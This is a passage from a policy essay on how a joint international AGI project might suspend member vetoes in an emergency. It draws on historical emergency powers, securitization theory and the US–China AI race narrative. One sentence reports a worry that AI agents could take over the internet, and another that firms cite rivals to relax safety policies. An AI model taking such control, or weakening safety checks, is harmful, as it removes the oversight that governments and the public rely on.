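The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran turned the veto round. The United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom and Germany had agreed with Iran that United Nations sanctions would end in return for limits on its nuclear programme. The Western governments wanted to be able to bring the sanctions back if Iran cheated. Under the Security Council's normal rules, Russia or China could have vetoed that. Resolution 2231 therefore reversed the question:

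1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is significant non-performance by Iran.
2. A 30-day period starts.
3. The Council votes on whether to *continue* the sanctions relief. As with any resolution of substance, this needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto.
4. If no such resolution passes in time, the old sanctions return automatically.

The veto still exists under this procedure, but it now helps the side that wants sanctions. One participant can start the process, and if it is also a permanent member, it can veto any attempt to stop it. Russia and China accepted this in advance. When the Council adopted the resolution unanimously, Russia's ambassador said it contained reliable filters for resolving disagreements, according to UN Press' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

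France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. On 19 September, a draft resolution to continue sanctions relief failed without a veto because it got only four of the nine votes it needed, with nine against and two abstentions (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). The British delegate argued that the process required only a participant's notification, while Russia said there were no legal grounds for the snapback (UN Press, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin.

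UN sanctions on Iran were due to return the day after the Council's vote. Russia told the Council that there had been no snapback and would be none, and Iran called the procedure void, according to UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). The snapback rule had worked as written, but the states that lost their veto through it refused to recognize the result. The United States had tried to use the rule in 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, but most of the Council held that it could not because it was no longer a participant.

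If a joint AGI project copied the Iran snapback rule directly, one member could announce that a rival was nearing dangerous AI and get a shorter safety review 30 days later unless the others voted to keep the full one. That seems to give a hawkish member far too much power. The Iran rule was easier to justify because it brought back sanctions that the UN Security Council had already adopted, while a shorter review would not restore anything the members had agreed to before.

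Reversed voting makes more sense as a way to *end* a suspension. The vetoes could come back after 30 days unless the members voted, under the ordinary rules, to keep them suspended. The amended ESM treaty has a similar rule for some credit lines. If a report finds that a borrower no longer meets the conditions, its access ends unless every director agrees to maintain it. Some constitutions go further and require a larger majority each time an emergency is renewed.

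### Silence at NATO

NATO decides by consensus, without voting. To avoid meeting over every text, its secretary general can circulate a draft decision with a deadline, often a day or two away. If no ally objects in time, the decision stands. An ally that objects has "broken silence", and negotiations resume. Other bodies use this method when time is short. Agence Europe reported that a European Union committee was running a silent procedure in July 2015 on a bridging loan to Greece, days before Greece had to repay the European Central Bank.

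A silence procedure removes delay and makes objectors act quickly and openly, but it doesn't overcome real opposition. In February 2003 the United States wanted NATO to plan the defence of Turkey in case of war with Iraq. Several allies thought this would treat the war as already decided. The secretary general put the plan under a silence procedure, and France and Belgium broke the silence with Germany's support. Six days later the allies took the question to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had not sat since 1966. Germany and Belgium dropped their opposition, and the committee approved the planning.

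NATO reached its decision through the smaller body after the deadline had failed, and it needed no emergency clause to do so. A joint AGI project should expect members to get around a founder's veto through any committee that leaves that founder out, such as one for security or intelligence, unless its treaty says which questions the committee can never settle.

### The Baruch Plan

The best-known attempt to remove a veto over a dangerous technology failed. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic activity. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones. Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of states that broke the rules, but he left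 the veto in place for all other matters.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied within days by proposing to ban atomic weapons first and destroy existing ones within three months. He refused any weakening of the veto. The Soviet Union expected to be in the minority both in the new authority and in the Council, and the veto was its main protection there. Baruch's plan would have required it to give up that protection and open itself to inspection while the United States still had the only bombs.

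Dean Acheson, the American official who had overseen an earlier version of the plan, thought the language on punishment added nothing useful and was almost certain to prevent Soviet agreement. He had a point, since no UN vote could have forced a great power to accept punishment without a war. The Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none at the end of December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto.

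Estonia and the Soviet Union both faced a rule under which others could outvote them. Estonia accepted it, by one judge's vote, because it expected to gain from membership and the other members were its partners. The Soviet Union rejected it because it expected to be the target. The founders in Forethought's plan are closer to Estonia's position, so they might well accept a clause against an outside rival. But MacAskill also hopes that China will join. China would probably see a clause that let the other members suspend its vetoes in order to act against it much as the Soviet Union saw Baruch's.

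## Emergency powers in constitutions and how they have been abused

Governments have far more experience of suspending rules at home than of suspending vetoes in international bodies. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2024), by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, about 90% of countries have emergency provisions in their constitutions, and at least 137 declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. These provisions usually shift power from parliament and the courts to the executive for a limited time. A fast-track authority in a joint AGI project would similarly shift power away from the members with vetoes.

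### The Roman dictatorship

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman 2004) describes the Roman Republic's strict procedure for appointing a dictator. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the two consuls, Rome's chief magistrates, appoint one. A consul could not appoint himself, so the consuls had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator served for six months at most, could not renew the term, and depended on the Senate for money. He could put down revolts and repel attacks but could not start an offensive war. Rome named about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none broke the six-month rule.

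The Roman dictatorship fell out of use after 202 BC. After winning a civil war, Sulla revived it in 82 BC without a time limit, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both men had armies loyal to them personally, so nobody could enforce the old rules.

In 1921 the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, distinguished two kinds of dictatorship. A commissarial dictator suspends the constitution to save it, under a commission that ends when the job is done, while a sovereign dictator uses the crisis to replace the constitution. A year later Schmitt wrote that the sovereign is whoever "decides on the exception", meaning that real power belongs to the person who can declare the emergency.

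Emergency powers in a joint AGI project could go from commissarial to sovereign without anyone planning it. Suppose the members suspend their vetoes for three months so that the project can reach AGI first. If one government controls the system when the three months end, it may not matter that the vetoes formally return.

### Statutes and open lawbreaking

Many democracies now handle emergencies through ordinary statutes, which John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino called the legislative model in *The Law of Exception* (2004). Parliament gives the government special powers, monitors their use, investigates abuses, and extends or ends the powers. In Britain, one of their examples, independent commissions watch how the government applies anti-terrorism laws. The United States also fits the model, since the president's emergency powers come mainly from Congress and not from the Constitution (Goitein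 2025, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*). The model's weakness is that a statute normally stays in force until it is repealed, so special powers can quietly become permanent.

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, suggests that officials facing a catastrophe should sometimes break the law openly and then ask the public to approve. The law doesn't change, so the next government inherits no new power. Gross sees an advantage in officials being unsure of approval, because it makes breaking the law riskier for them. Ackerman objects that officials who treat lawlessness as a virtue may stir up more panic to stay above the law.

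The officials Gross describes still have to face courts and voters afterwards. But in a joint AGI project, a government that broke the treaty and got AGI first might have much less to fear from its partners, so their approval of the breach would mean little.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman wrote after the attacks of September 2001 and feared a cycle in which every attack leaves more permanent restrictions behind. The proposal accepts that governments will get emergency powers during a panic, and concentrates on making those powers hard to keep:

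- The executive may act alone for one week if the legislature is in session, or two weeks at most if it is not.
- A simple majority of the legislature can then sustain the emergency for two or three months.
- The next two months require 60%, the two after that 70%, and any further extension 80%.
- When an emergency has expired, the majority needed to declare a new one comes down again in the same steps, so that the government can't restart it straight away.

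The need for ever larger majorities would also give the government more reason to hide its mistakes. Ackerman therefore wants opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the oversight committees, which would have immediate access to all documents. An opposition-led inquiry would report within a year of the emergency's end.

South Africa has a simpler version. Parliament can approve an emergency for 21 days and extend it once by simple majority for up to three months, but every later extension needs a 60% majority. Ackerman points out that this may not be enough when one party dominates, as the African National Congress did with 266 of 400 seats. Poland instead limits emergencies to 90 days plus one 60-day extension. Ackerman thinks this limit invites lawbreaking, because the danger may well outlast it.

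If the nine founders in Forethought's plan had one vote each, Ackerman's percentages would work out like this:

| Time since the first vote | Majority needed | Founders needed | Objectors who can end the suspension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months 1 and 2 | More than half | 5 | 5 |
| Months 3 and 4 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| Months 5 and 6 | 70% | 7 | 3 |
| After six months | 80% | 8 | 2 |

In the story of the three-month warning, two founders object to a shorter review. Under this schedule they could not end the suspension until six months had passed. By then the ordinary review would have finished, and the project would have been using the unreviewed system for about three months. Rising majorities protect well against an emergency that never ends, but they do little to prevent a single irreversible step, such as releasing a model's weights.

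### Weimar Germany

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take the measures needed to restore public order, use the army, and suspend seven basic rights. It had some success at first. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used it more than a hundred times, including against uprisings and during the hyperinflation of 1923, and the republic survived.

The Reichstag, the national parliament, could cancel the president's measures by a simple majority, but the president could dissolve the Reichstag. In July 1930 the Reichstag cancelled a decree that imposed the government's budget. President Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a similar decree. In the election that followed, the Nazi party grew from 12 seats to 107.

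Emergency decrees then became the normal way to govern. Hindenburg issued five in 1930 and around 60 in 1932, while the number of laws the Reichstag passed fell from 98 to 5. After the Reichstag building burned in February 1933, Hindenburg used Article 48 to suspend free speech, free assembly and protection against arbitrary arrest. That decree stayed in force until 1945.

In July 1932, Chancellor Franz von Papen used Article 48 to take over the government of Prussia, by far the largest German state. Of all the uses of Article 48, this one most resembles a dispute inside a joint project. Prussia had a large police force, but its ministers went to court instead of resisting. In October the court restored some of their rights, such as representing Prussia in the upper house, but left Papen's side in control of the state's administration.

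### The United States

In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, including one Franklin Roosevelt declared over the banks in 1933, according to Little, writing for the History channel. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended those four and required presidents to announce any new emergency and renew it every year. The president's emergency powers are set out in many other laws, not in the act itself, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*.

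The yearly expiry has had little effect. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 33 declarations between November 1979 and mid-September 2001, and nine of them were still in force in June 2026. The oldest blocks Iranian government property and dates from the hostage crisis in Tehran. Another, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, but presidents have kept renewing it.

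In September 2026, President Trump renewed the national emergency declared after the 2001 attacks for the 25th year (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026). The total number of emergencies was 48, according to The Preamble's title, and Trump has since declared another to protect the electricity grid (The White House, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026). Declarations are also getting more frequent. Presidents declared an average of about seven per four-year term from 1981 until Trump's second term, and Trump declared that many in his first month back, according to The Spokesman-Review.

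A US president can renew a national emergency with a signature, but Congress needs two thirds of both houses to end one over the president's veto. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let a majority in both houses end an emergency without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983, and since 1985 Congress has needed a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution. The House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell short of two thirds, so the emergency remained in force.

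US courts have been more willing to limit a president's powers in an emergency than to question whether the emergency exists. In 2025 Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on foreign threats, to impose tariffs on most of the world. The Supreme Court ruled six to three in February 2026 that the law does not authorize tariffs. It did not decide whether the emergencies he had declared were real.

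On the day of the ruling, Trump signed an order ending some of the tariffs, but the emergencies behind them could continue. The Brennan Center list shows that ten days later he renewed one of those emergencies, the Iranian emergency from 1995.

### South Korea

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government and siding with North Korea. A military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and soldiers entered the building. But 190 of the 300 members got inside, some by climbing fences, and about two and a half hours after the declaration they voted unanimously to end martial law. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members vote for it, and Yoon did so before dawn. The Assembly impeached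 him eleven days later, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

Yoon, like Hindenburg, could declare the emergency himself and then use the powers it gave him. But he could not dissolve the Assembly, and its members could end martial law by a simple majority. They succeeded partly because the soldiers did not stop the vote by force. A joint AGI project could give its members the same right to end a suspension, but it would be useless if they could not meet within hours or if the project's staff ignored their vote.

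### Evidence from many countries

Famous cases are a biased sample, because people mostly remember the emergencies that went badly. *Autocratization by Decree*, by the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, covers sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and finds that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. In an earlier analysis, which Lührmann and Rooney describe in the Good Authority article *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), the figure was 59%. That analysis used ratings by more than 3,000 country experts, which showed 54 substantial declines or breakdowns in democracy, and controlled for factors such as economic development and inequality.

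These are relative increases. If a democracy normally had a 2% risk of decline in a given year, a 75% increase would raise it to 3.5%, so most emergencies would still end without a decline.

It is unclear how much of the increase the emergencies cause. A severe crisis can lead to an emergency and also damage democracy directly, and a leader who already plans to take more power may declare an emergency as a convenient way to do it. Lührmann and Rooney write in the 2019 article that emergencies "coincide" with decline. In their example of Turkey, the 2016 coup attempt was real, and President Erdoğan's government used the emergency to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000. Erdoğan might have tightened his control anyway, but probably not so quickly.

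*Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, examines when governments break their own emergency rules. It compiles 853 emergency declarations and identifies 115 of them, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Surprisingly, unlawful emergencies were also more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them.

In *Covid and the Constitution* (2026), by contrast, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies. Better rule of law and more permissive emergency provisions both added to the risk. This might be partly because governments bound by more rules have more they can break. These studies don't support a simple claim that stricter clauses prevent abuse.

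The book *State of Emergency* (2024) finds that governments declare more emergencies over natural disasters when the procedure for declaring one is easier, but it finds no such effect for political turmoil. A rival's breakout is probably more like turmoil, because people will disagree about whether it is happening. If so, a higher threshold for declaring an emergency may not reduce false alarms much.

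Natural disasters allow a better test of cause and effect because a government can't invent one. In data on up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, disasters that affected similar numbers of people killed more people where the constitution gave the executive larger emergency powers. This seems to be strong evidence against large powers. However, the pattern did not clearly depend on whether the government declared an emergency, so it may partly reflect other differences between the countries.

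Some of the evidence on emergency rule is favorable. *The Bound Executive* surveyed more than 100 countries during the pandemic and found that legislatures, courts and regional governments often restrained national leaders.

### Who declares, when it ends and who checks

Few countries keep those who declare an emergency from gaining its powers as strictly as Rome did. In 2017, 81% of constitutions with emergency provisions let the head of state declare an emergency, up from 59% in 1950, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. Only 56% required anyone else to approve the declaration. Goitein warns that leaders who want to rule by decree can find it irresistible to exploit or invent crises. Rooney (2019) argues in *Emergency Powers in Democracies and International Conflict* that such powers can even give a leader a rational motive for conflict with other countries. The same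 concern applies to a joint project that could use its emergency powers against a rival.

In Germany in 1930, the United States in 2019 and South Korea in 2024, the person who declared the emergency stood to gain from it. Only the South Korean emergency ended within hours, mainly because people who did not benefit from it could end it. In Germany the president could dissolve the parliament that tried to end the emergency, and in the United States the president could veto Congress's decision to end it. An expiry date also achieves little when the person who holds the powers can renew them alone.

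Courts have rarely made up for weak rules on ending emergency powers. Rytter argues in *Human Rights and Judicial Review in Times of Emergency or Crisis* that judges should defer more to a government's view of the threat than to its choice of measures, because the government usually knows more about the facts. This is reasonable, but it leaves an invented or exaggerated threat largely unchallenged. In *Korematsu* (1944), the US Supreme Court accepted the military's case for removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Congress waited until 1988 to compensate the people who had been held in camps.

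### How far the comparison holds

A joint AGI project would have no courts, press, voters or opposition party of its own. Members that voted against a suspension could serve as the opposition, and Ackerman's oversight rule could be adapted to give them most of the seats on the committee supervising the suspension and access to all its documents. The project might also be more exposed than a country, because many emergency measures can be reversed, as South Korea's were. A country that copies a released model will not give it back.

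However, the members can resist in ways that citizens under emergency rule cannot. They have their own armies and intelligence services, and they can stop paying. In Forethought's plan, some of them also host data centres, hold pieces of the key to the model's weights, or supply parts of the chip industry. A member that invented a threat would risk losing the others' cooperation, so the 75% figure probably doesn't apply to nine governments in a treaty.

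Power outside the common institutions does not always help, though. Prussia had thousands of police and did not use them against Papen. In India, emergency measures and a constitutional change in 2018 and 2019 together effectively ended the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. In a joint AGI project, the partners' means of resisting would also weaken over time. Threatening to withhold chips or money is effective while the project still needs them, but may have little effect once one government controls a working AGI. Partners who want to object would therefore have to do so early, when they know least about whether the danger from the rival is real.

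The Roman rule would be hard to copy. A joint project could rule that the member with the most to gain from a suspension may not declare the emergency. In Forethought's plan, that member would probably be the United States, which runs the project from day to day. But the United States probably also knows more than the other founders about what a rival is doing, so the rule would leave the decision to governments that depend on American reports.

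## How a rival's progress comes to be treated as an emergency

Before a project can use an emergency power, someone has to convince the others that there is an emergency. Founders that depend on American reports would probably first hear of a rival's breakout from another government and would have to decide whether to accept the claim. Political scientists call this step securitization, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies breaking normal rules.

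Securitization theory began with the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995). Wæver treats calling something a security problem as a speech act, meaning that saying it does something, as making a promise or a bet does. Leaders who say it claim a special right to use whatever means they need to block the problem. Wæver thinks it is hard to stop them from abusing this right, and compares opposing them to playing a game in which the other side can change the rules at any time.

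In this theory, a security problem threatens a state's ability to govern itself, so it comes before everything else. AGI fits that description unusually well, because a government that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage can argue that nothing else on the agenda will matter if that happens. That argument is persuasive whether or not the rival is close to such an advantage.

### The parts of the claim

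Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its fullest form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Its main parts all have counterparts in the story of the three-month warning:

- A speaker presents the issue as a threat. In the story, this is the member that reports on the outside laboratory.
- The speaker names something that the threat would destroy, which the theory calls the referent object. The reporting member could name the project's lead, the members' independence or the survival of humanity.
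- An audience accepts or rejects the claim. Here it is mainly the other eight founders, though the review board also has to be convinced.
- The speaker asks for an extraordinary measure, one that breaks the normal rules. In the story, this is a shorter review despite the objections of two members and the board.

Buzan and colleagues also describe "functional actors", who affect the outcome without making the claim. The company contracted to develop AGI would be one, since it could gain from a larger and faster project.

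E-International Relations' *Does Security exist outside of the speech act?* explains that such a claim is only a "securitizing move", which succeeds if the audience accepts it. According to the 1998 book, a claim is more likely to succeed if it includes a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out. The three-month warning includes all three. The same intelligence might support a less dramatic statement, such as a one-in-four chance within three months and an even chance within a year, but that would probably persuade fewer members, even if it described the evidence better.

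### Accepting the measure in advance

In national politics, it is often unclear whether the audience for a claim of emergency is parliament, the press or the whole public. A joint project's treaty would settle this by specifying whose agreement is required to suspend vetoes. The looser voting rules then reduce how much agreement is needed. Under a silence rule, for example, a government that fails to reply has in effect accepted the claim.

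A fast-track clause also has members accept the extraordinary measure when they sign the treaty, perhaps years before a crisis, so that during the crisis they only have to accept that the threat exists. Buzan and colleagues describe something similar for lasting threats such as invasion, where states build permanent institutions and no longer have to argue for urgency each time.

Agreeing on a suspension clause in advance lets members decide calmly how far a suspension may go. But it also makes a suspension easier to justify, because a member who shows that the rival is close may no longer have to show that a shorter review is the right response, even if a mutual halt or better security would work better.

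### Context and power

The political scientist Thierry Balzacq argued in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005) that Wæver and colleagues paid too much attention to the words used to declare an emergency. He argued that whether an audience accepts the claim also depends on the circumstances, what the audience already fears and how much power each side has. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. Trump's adviser David Sacks said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. The same argument would probably have persuaded fewer people a month earlier, before R1 came out.

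Balzacq also separates moral support, meaning that the audience is convinced, from formal support, such as a vote in parliament. A joint AGI project could easily get formal support without moral support. Most of the other founders in Forethought's draft depend on the United States for their defence, so six founders voting for a suspension that Washington wants would be weak evidence that they believe the warning. Whether they hand over their pieces of the key to the model's weights would be a second test of their support.

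### When securitization is justified

Rita Floyd, another political scientist, asks when people ought to accept such a claim. *The Morality of Security* (2019) adapts the tests that philosophers apply to wars. In simplified form, Floyd requires that:

- the threat is real and likely enough
- the thing under threat deserves protection because it serves basic human needs
- the speaker sincerely means to protect it
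- the expected good is greater than the expected harm
- emergency measures have a better chance of success than the alternatives

Floyd also wants the measures to do as little harm as possible and to stop when the threat is over.

The fourth test is close to the expected-loss comparison for speeding up. The second is hard to meet for a member that wants to protect the project's lead, because a lead isn't valuable in itself, so the member would have to say what people would suffer if the project lost it. The third test concerns sincerity, which nobody can observe directly, but the other members can see whether the member accepts limits on the suspension. A member that only wants to meet the threat should be fairly willing to accept an expiry date and an inquiry afterwards.

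### Research on the AI race narrative

The closest real counterpart to a breakout claim is the claim that the United States is racing China to build AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts that in 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. In the theory's terms, this was a securitizing move with Congress as its audience. It has not fully succeeded, since private companies still build the leading American systems, but the idea of a race has spread. *Against racing to AGI* reports that the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win.

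In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, builds on their work and warns that race talk turns ethical considerations into "impediments" and makes safety precautions and cooperation between research groups less likely. If so, a breakout claim could weaken the safety review even if the members never vote to suspend any vetoes.

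In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh went further, arguing that the US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. According to this argument, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents at length, almost only Western speakers promote the strong form of the story, many of them stand to gain from it, and the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

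Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues then traced who had used the race story and how they benefited. One of the colleagues described the results in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and linked it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

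According to the article, China's main national AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state project would need.

This kind of research can show who made a claim and who gained from it, but not whether the speaker believed it. Transformer grants that some advocates of the race story are sincere. It also discloses that its main funder has close links to Anthropic, so the critics have interests too.

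He and Heeks reviewed the literature more systematically in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*. They searched two databases for the phrase "AI cold war", kept 62 publications dated up to 2024, and added selected policy documents. They found that the narrative rests mainly on AI's military uses and on ideological competition. Critics argued that it exaggerates China's abilities, serves technology and defence companies, and harms cooperation. Because He and Heeks reviewed arguments, their findings don't show how common each view is among officials.

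Jinghan Zeng, one of those critics, wrote in 2022 that existing analyses vastly exaggerate China's progress in AI and the geopolitical threat from it. Yet Zeng had also argued, in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. So Beijing can also use a threat to spur action, even if it rarely talks about a race to AGI.

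*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares networks of words that occur together in official AI policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China. All three governments use words such as "safety" and "risk", but in very different contexts, which the researchers take as evidence that their approaches are incompatible. Official texts don't necessarily show what officials think, but the founders of a joint project could likewise all sign a clause about a "dangerous capability" and later find that they meant different things by it.

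### The same threat and different measures

People who agree about the AI race often want opposite policies. The Biden administration cited the race to justify keeping advanced chips from China. Sacks cited it to argue that Chinese AI should run on American chips, and Nvidia called export controls misguided. According to Lawfare, lobbyists cited it to argue that Congress should stop American states from making their own AI laws. A founder could likewise accept every claim about a rival laboratory and still reasonably ask why those claims justify a shorter review.

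In September 2026, two AI executives called for restraint because of the threat from AI itself, while President Trump refused it because of the threat from China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and worried that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman also backed slower development and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and said that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

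The slowdown call also met resistance elsewhere. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media described it as an American strategy to contain China, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. This fits Balzacq's point about context. A joint project's warning about a rival could meet similar resistance, especially if China were a member.

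Almost everyone in this dispute had a stake in it. Trump and his allies treated the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). American laboratories were losing their commercial edge to cheaper Chinese models (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). On the other side, Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells AI chips, agreed with Trump that people were too alarmed, and AI shares had slipped at the prospect of a slowdown.

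Companies can also use both threats at once. In November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic accused their managers of putting the race above safety, while executives stressed that China could overtake American companies if the United States held back, according to an Axios investigation relayed in The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Some companies have written a rival's progress into their safety policies as a reason to relax them.

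### Whether the threat is real

The main objection to securitization theory is that it explains how people come to accept a threat but not whether the threat exists. For Wæver, something is by definition a security problem when elites declare it to be one. On that view, a rival's real breakout and an invented one look the same. Balzacq objects that nothing we say about a typhoon changes what it is, and that some threats can wreck a society whatever we call them. A rival's AI system would be a threat of this kind if it worked.

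A chip company can be right that export controls backfire, and a laboratory that wants subsidies can be right that its competitor is close, even though each has a stake in the claim. He and Heeks note that even some critics of the cold war story think it rests partly on real security concerns. Governments have exaggerated some threats and missed others, so a member's motives are a reason to check its report but not to reject it.

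Some of the evidence against the race story is also out of date. He and Heeks cite a comparison in which the United States had produced 61 notable AI models and China 15, but by mid-2026 the estimated performance gap between the two countries' models was small. China's published plans are better evidence about its government than about its companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and a breakout could come from a single laboratory.

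A false or exaggerated claim about a rival's progress can also become true. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, argues that the arms race story is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. In a small example reported by Transformer, a participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that the opening line of the United States' AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Suspending vetoes would send a much stronger signal, and the rival might speed up in response. The project could keep its vote secret, but then fewer people could check the claim about the rival.

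Securitization theory also favors calm. Diskaya explains in *Towards a Critical Securitization Theory* that the Copenhagen School (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde) generally regards security as a failure of normal politics. This is a sensible attitude to most issues, but normal politics might be too slow in a breakout. Calm can also be a political choice, since a member that can't afford a sprint, or that sells chips to the rival's home state, has a reason to play down a true report. And if members learn from the theory to distrust every alarm, honest members will have more trouble raising one.

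### Using the theory in a crisis

Even so, the theory can help members by prompting them to ask the reporting member exactly what is under threat, and to hold it to its answer. If the rival's system threatens the members' independence, a faster project might protect them. If it threatens humanity because nobody can control it, hurrying an unreviewed system into use adds to the same danger. A member that switches answers during the debate has probably not made its case for a shorter review.

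The other members can also ask whether the member wanted the measure before it had the report. OpenAI, for example, presumably would have liked looser copyright rules even without competition from China. If a government has complained about the safety review for two years and then reports a breakout that requires a shorter one, the others should want more evidence than usual. The earlier complaints aren't conclusive, because a government that has long worried about a rival would also have complained early. The test should apply to objectors too, because opposition from a member that has opposed every acceleration, whatever the evidence, gives the others little information.

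## Exaggerated threats, missed threats and honest mistakes

If the three-month warning turns out to be false, the reporting government may have lied, left out evidence that weakened its case, or made an honest mistake. Its partners would want to know which, since a government that lied will probably lie again, while one that made an honest mistake mostly needs better sources. Until they know the warning is false, they also have to allow for it being correct.

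| Kind of report | What the government does | Signs at the time | Evidence afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lie | Reports what it believes to be false | It lets nobody near the source and makes no preparations of its own | Internal papers that contradict the report |
| Selective report | Leaves out doubts or contrary evidence | Its summary is more certain than its full assessment | Comparison of its claims with the whole file |
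| Honest error | Believes a false report | The case rests on one source or one untested assumption | Internal papers that agree with the report, and no threat |
| Correct warning | Reports a real threat accurately | Independent sources agree, and specific predictions come true | The capability turns up |

None of these signs is reliable alone. A government with a true warning may refuse access to protect a spy, and one that believes its own false report may prepare thoroughly for the threat. Later events don't always show whether a warning was correct. If the rival slows down because the project reacted, a correct warning will look false.

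### The German bomb

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and in April 1939 the German government started a uranium programme and banned uranium exports. Leading scientists warned President Roosevelt that the Nazis might be as much as two years ahead (Quinn 2014, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). This reasonable fear drove much of the early work on the Manhattan Project. But by the end of 1942 the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never built a large industrial programme, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

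Some of the Allies may have known early that Germany would not get a bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British scientists had learned this by the summer of 1943 but made little effort to alert the Americans, who did not accept what they did hear.

In 1943 the Americans set up the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and soldiers that followed the Allied armies to find out how far Germany had got with atomic weapons. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, it found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no such weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, thought it had succeeded only because it reached the sites before anyone could remove or alter the evidence. A joint AGI project could not send a team into a rival's laboratory, so it might go on believing a false warning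 for much longer.

Once the German threat had gone, the physicist Joseph Rotblat asked to leave the atomic bomb project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. The work continued. According to *Rotblat Account*, others who shared his doubts stayed because they were curious whether the theory would work, hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

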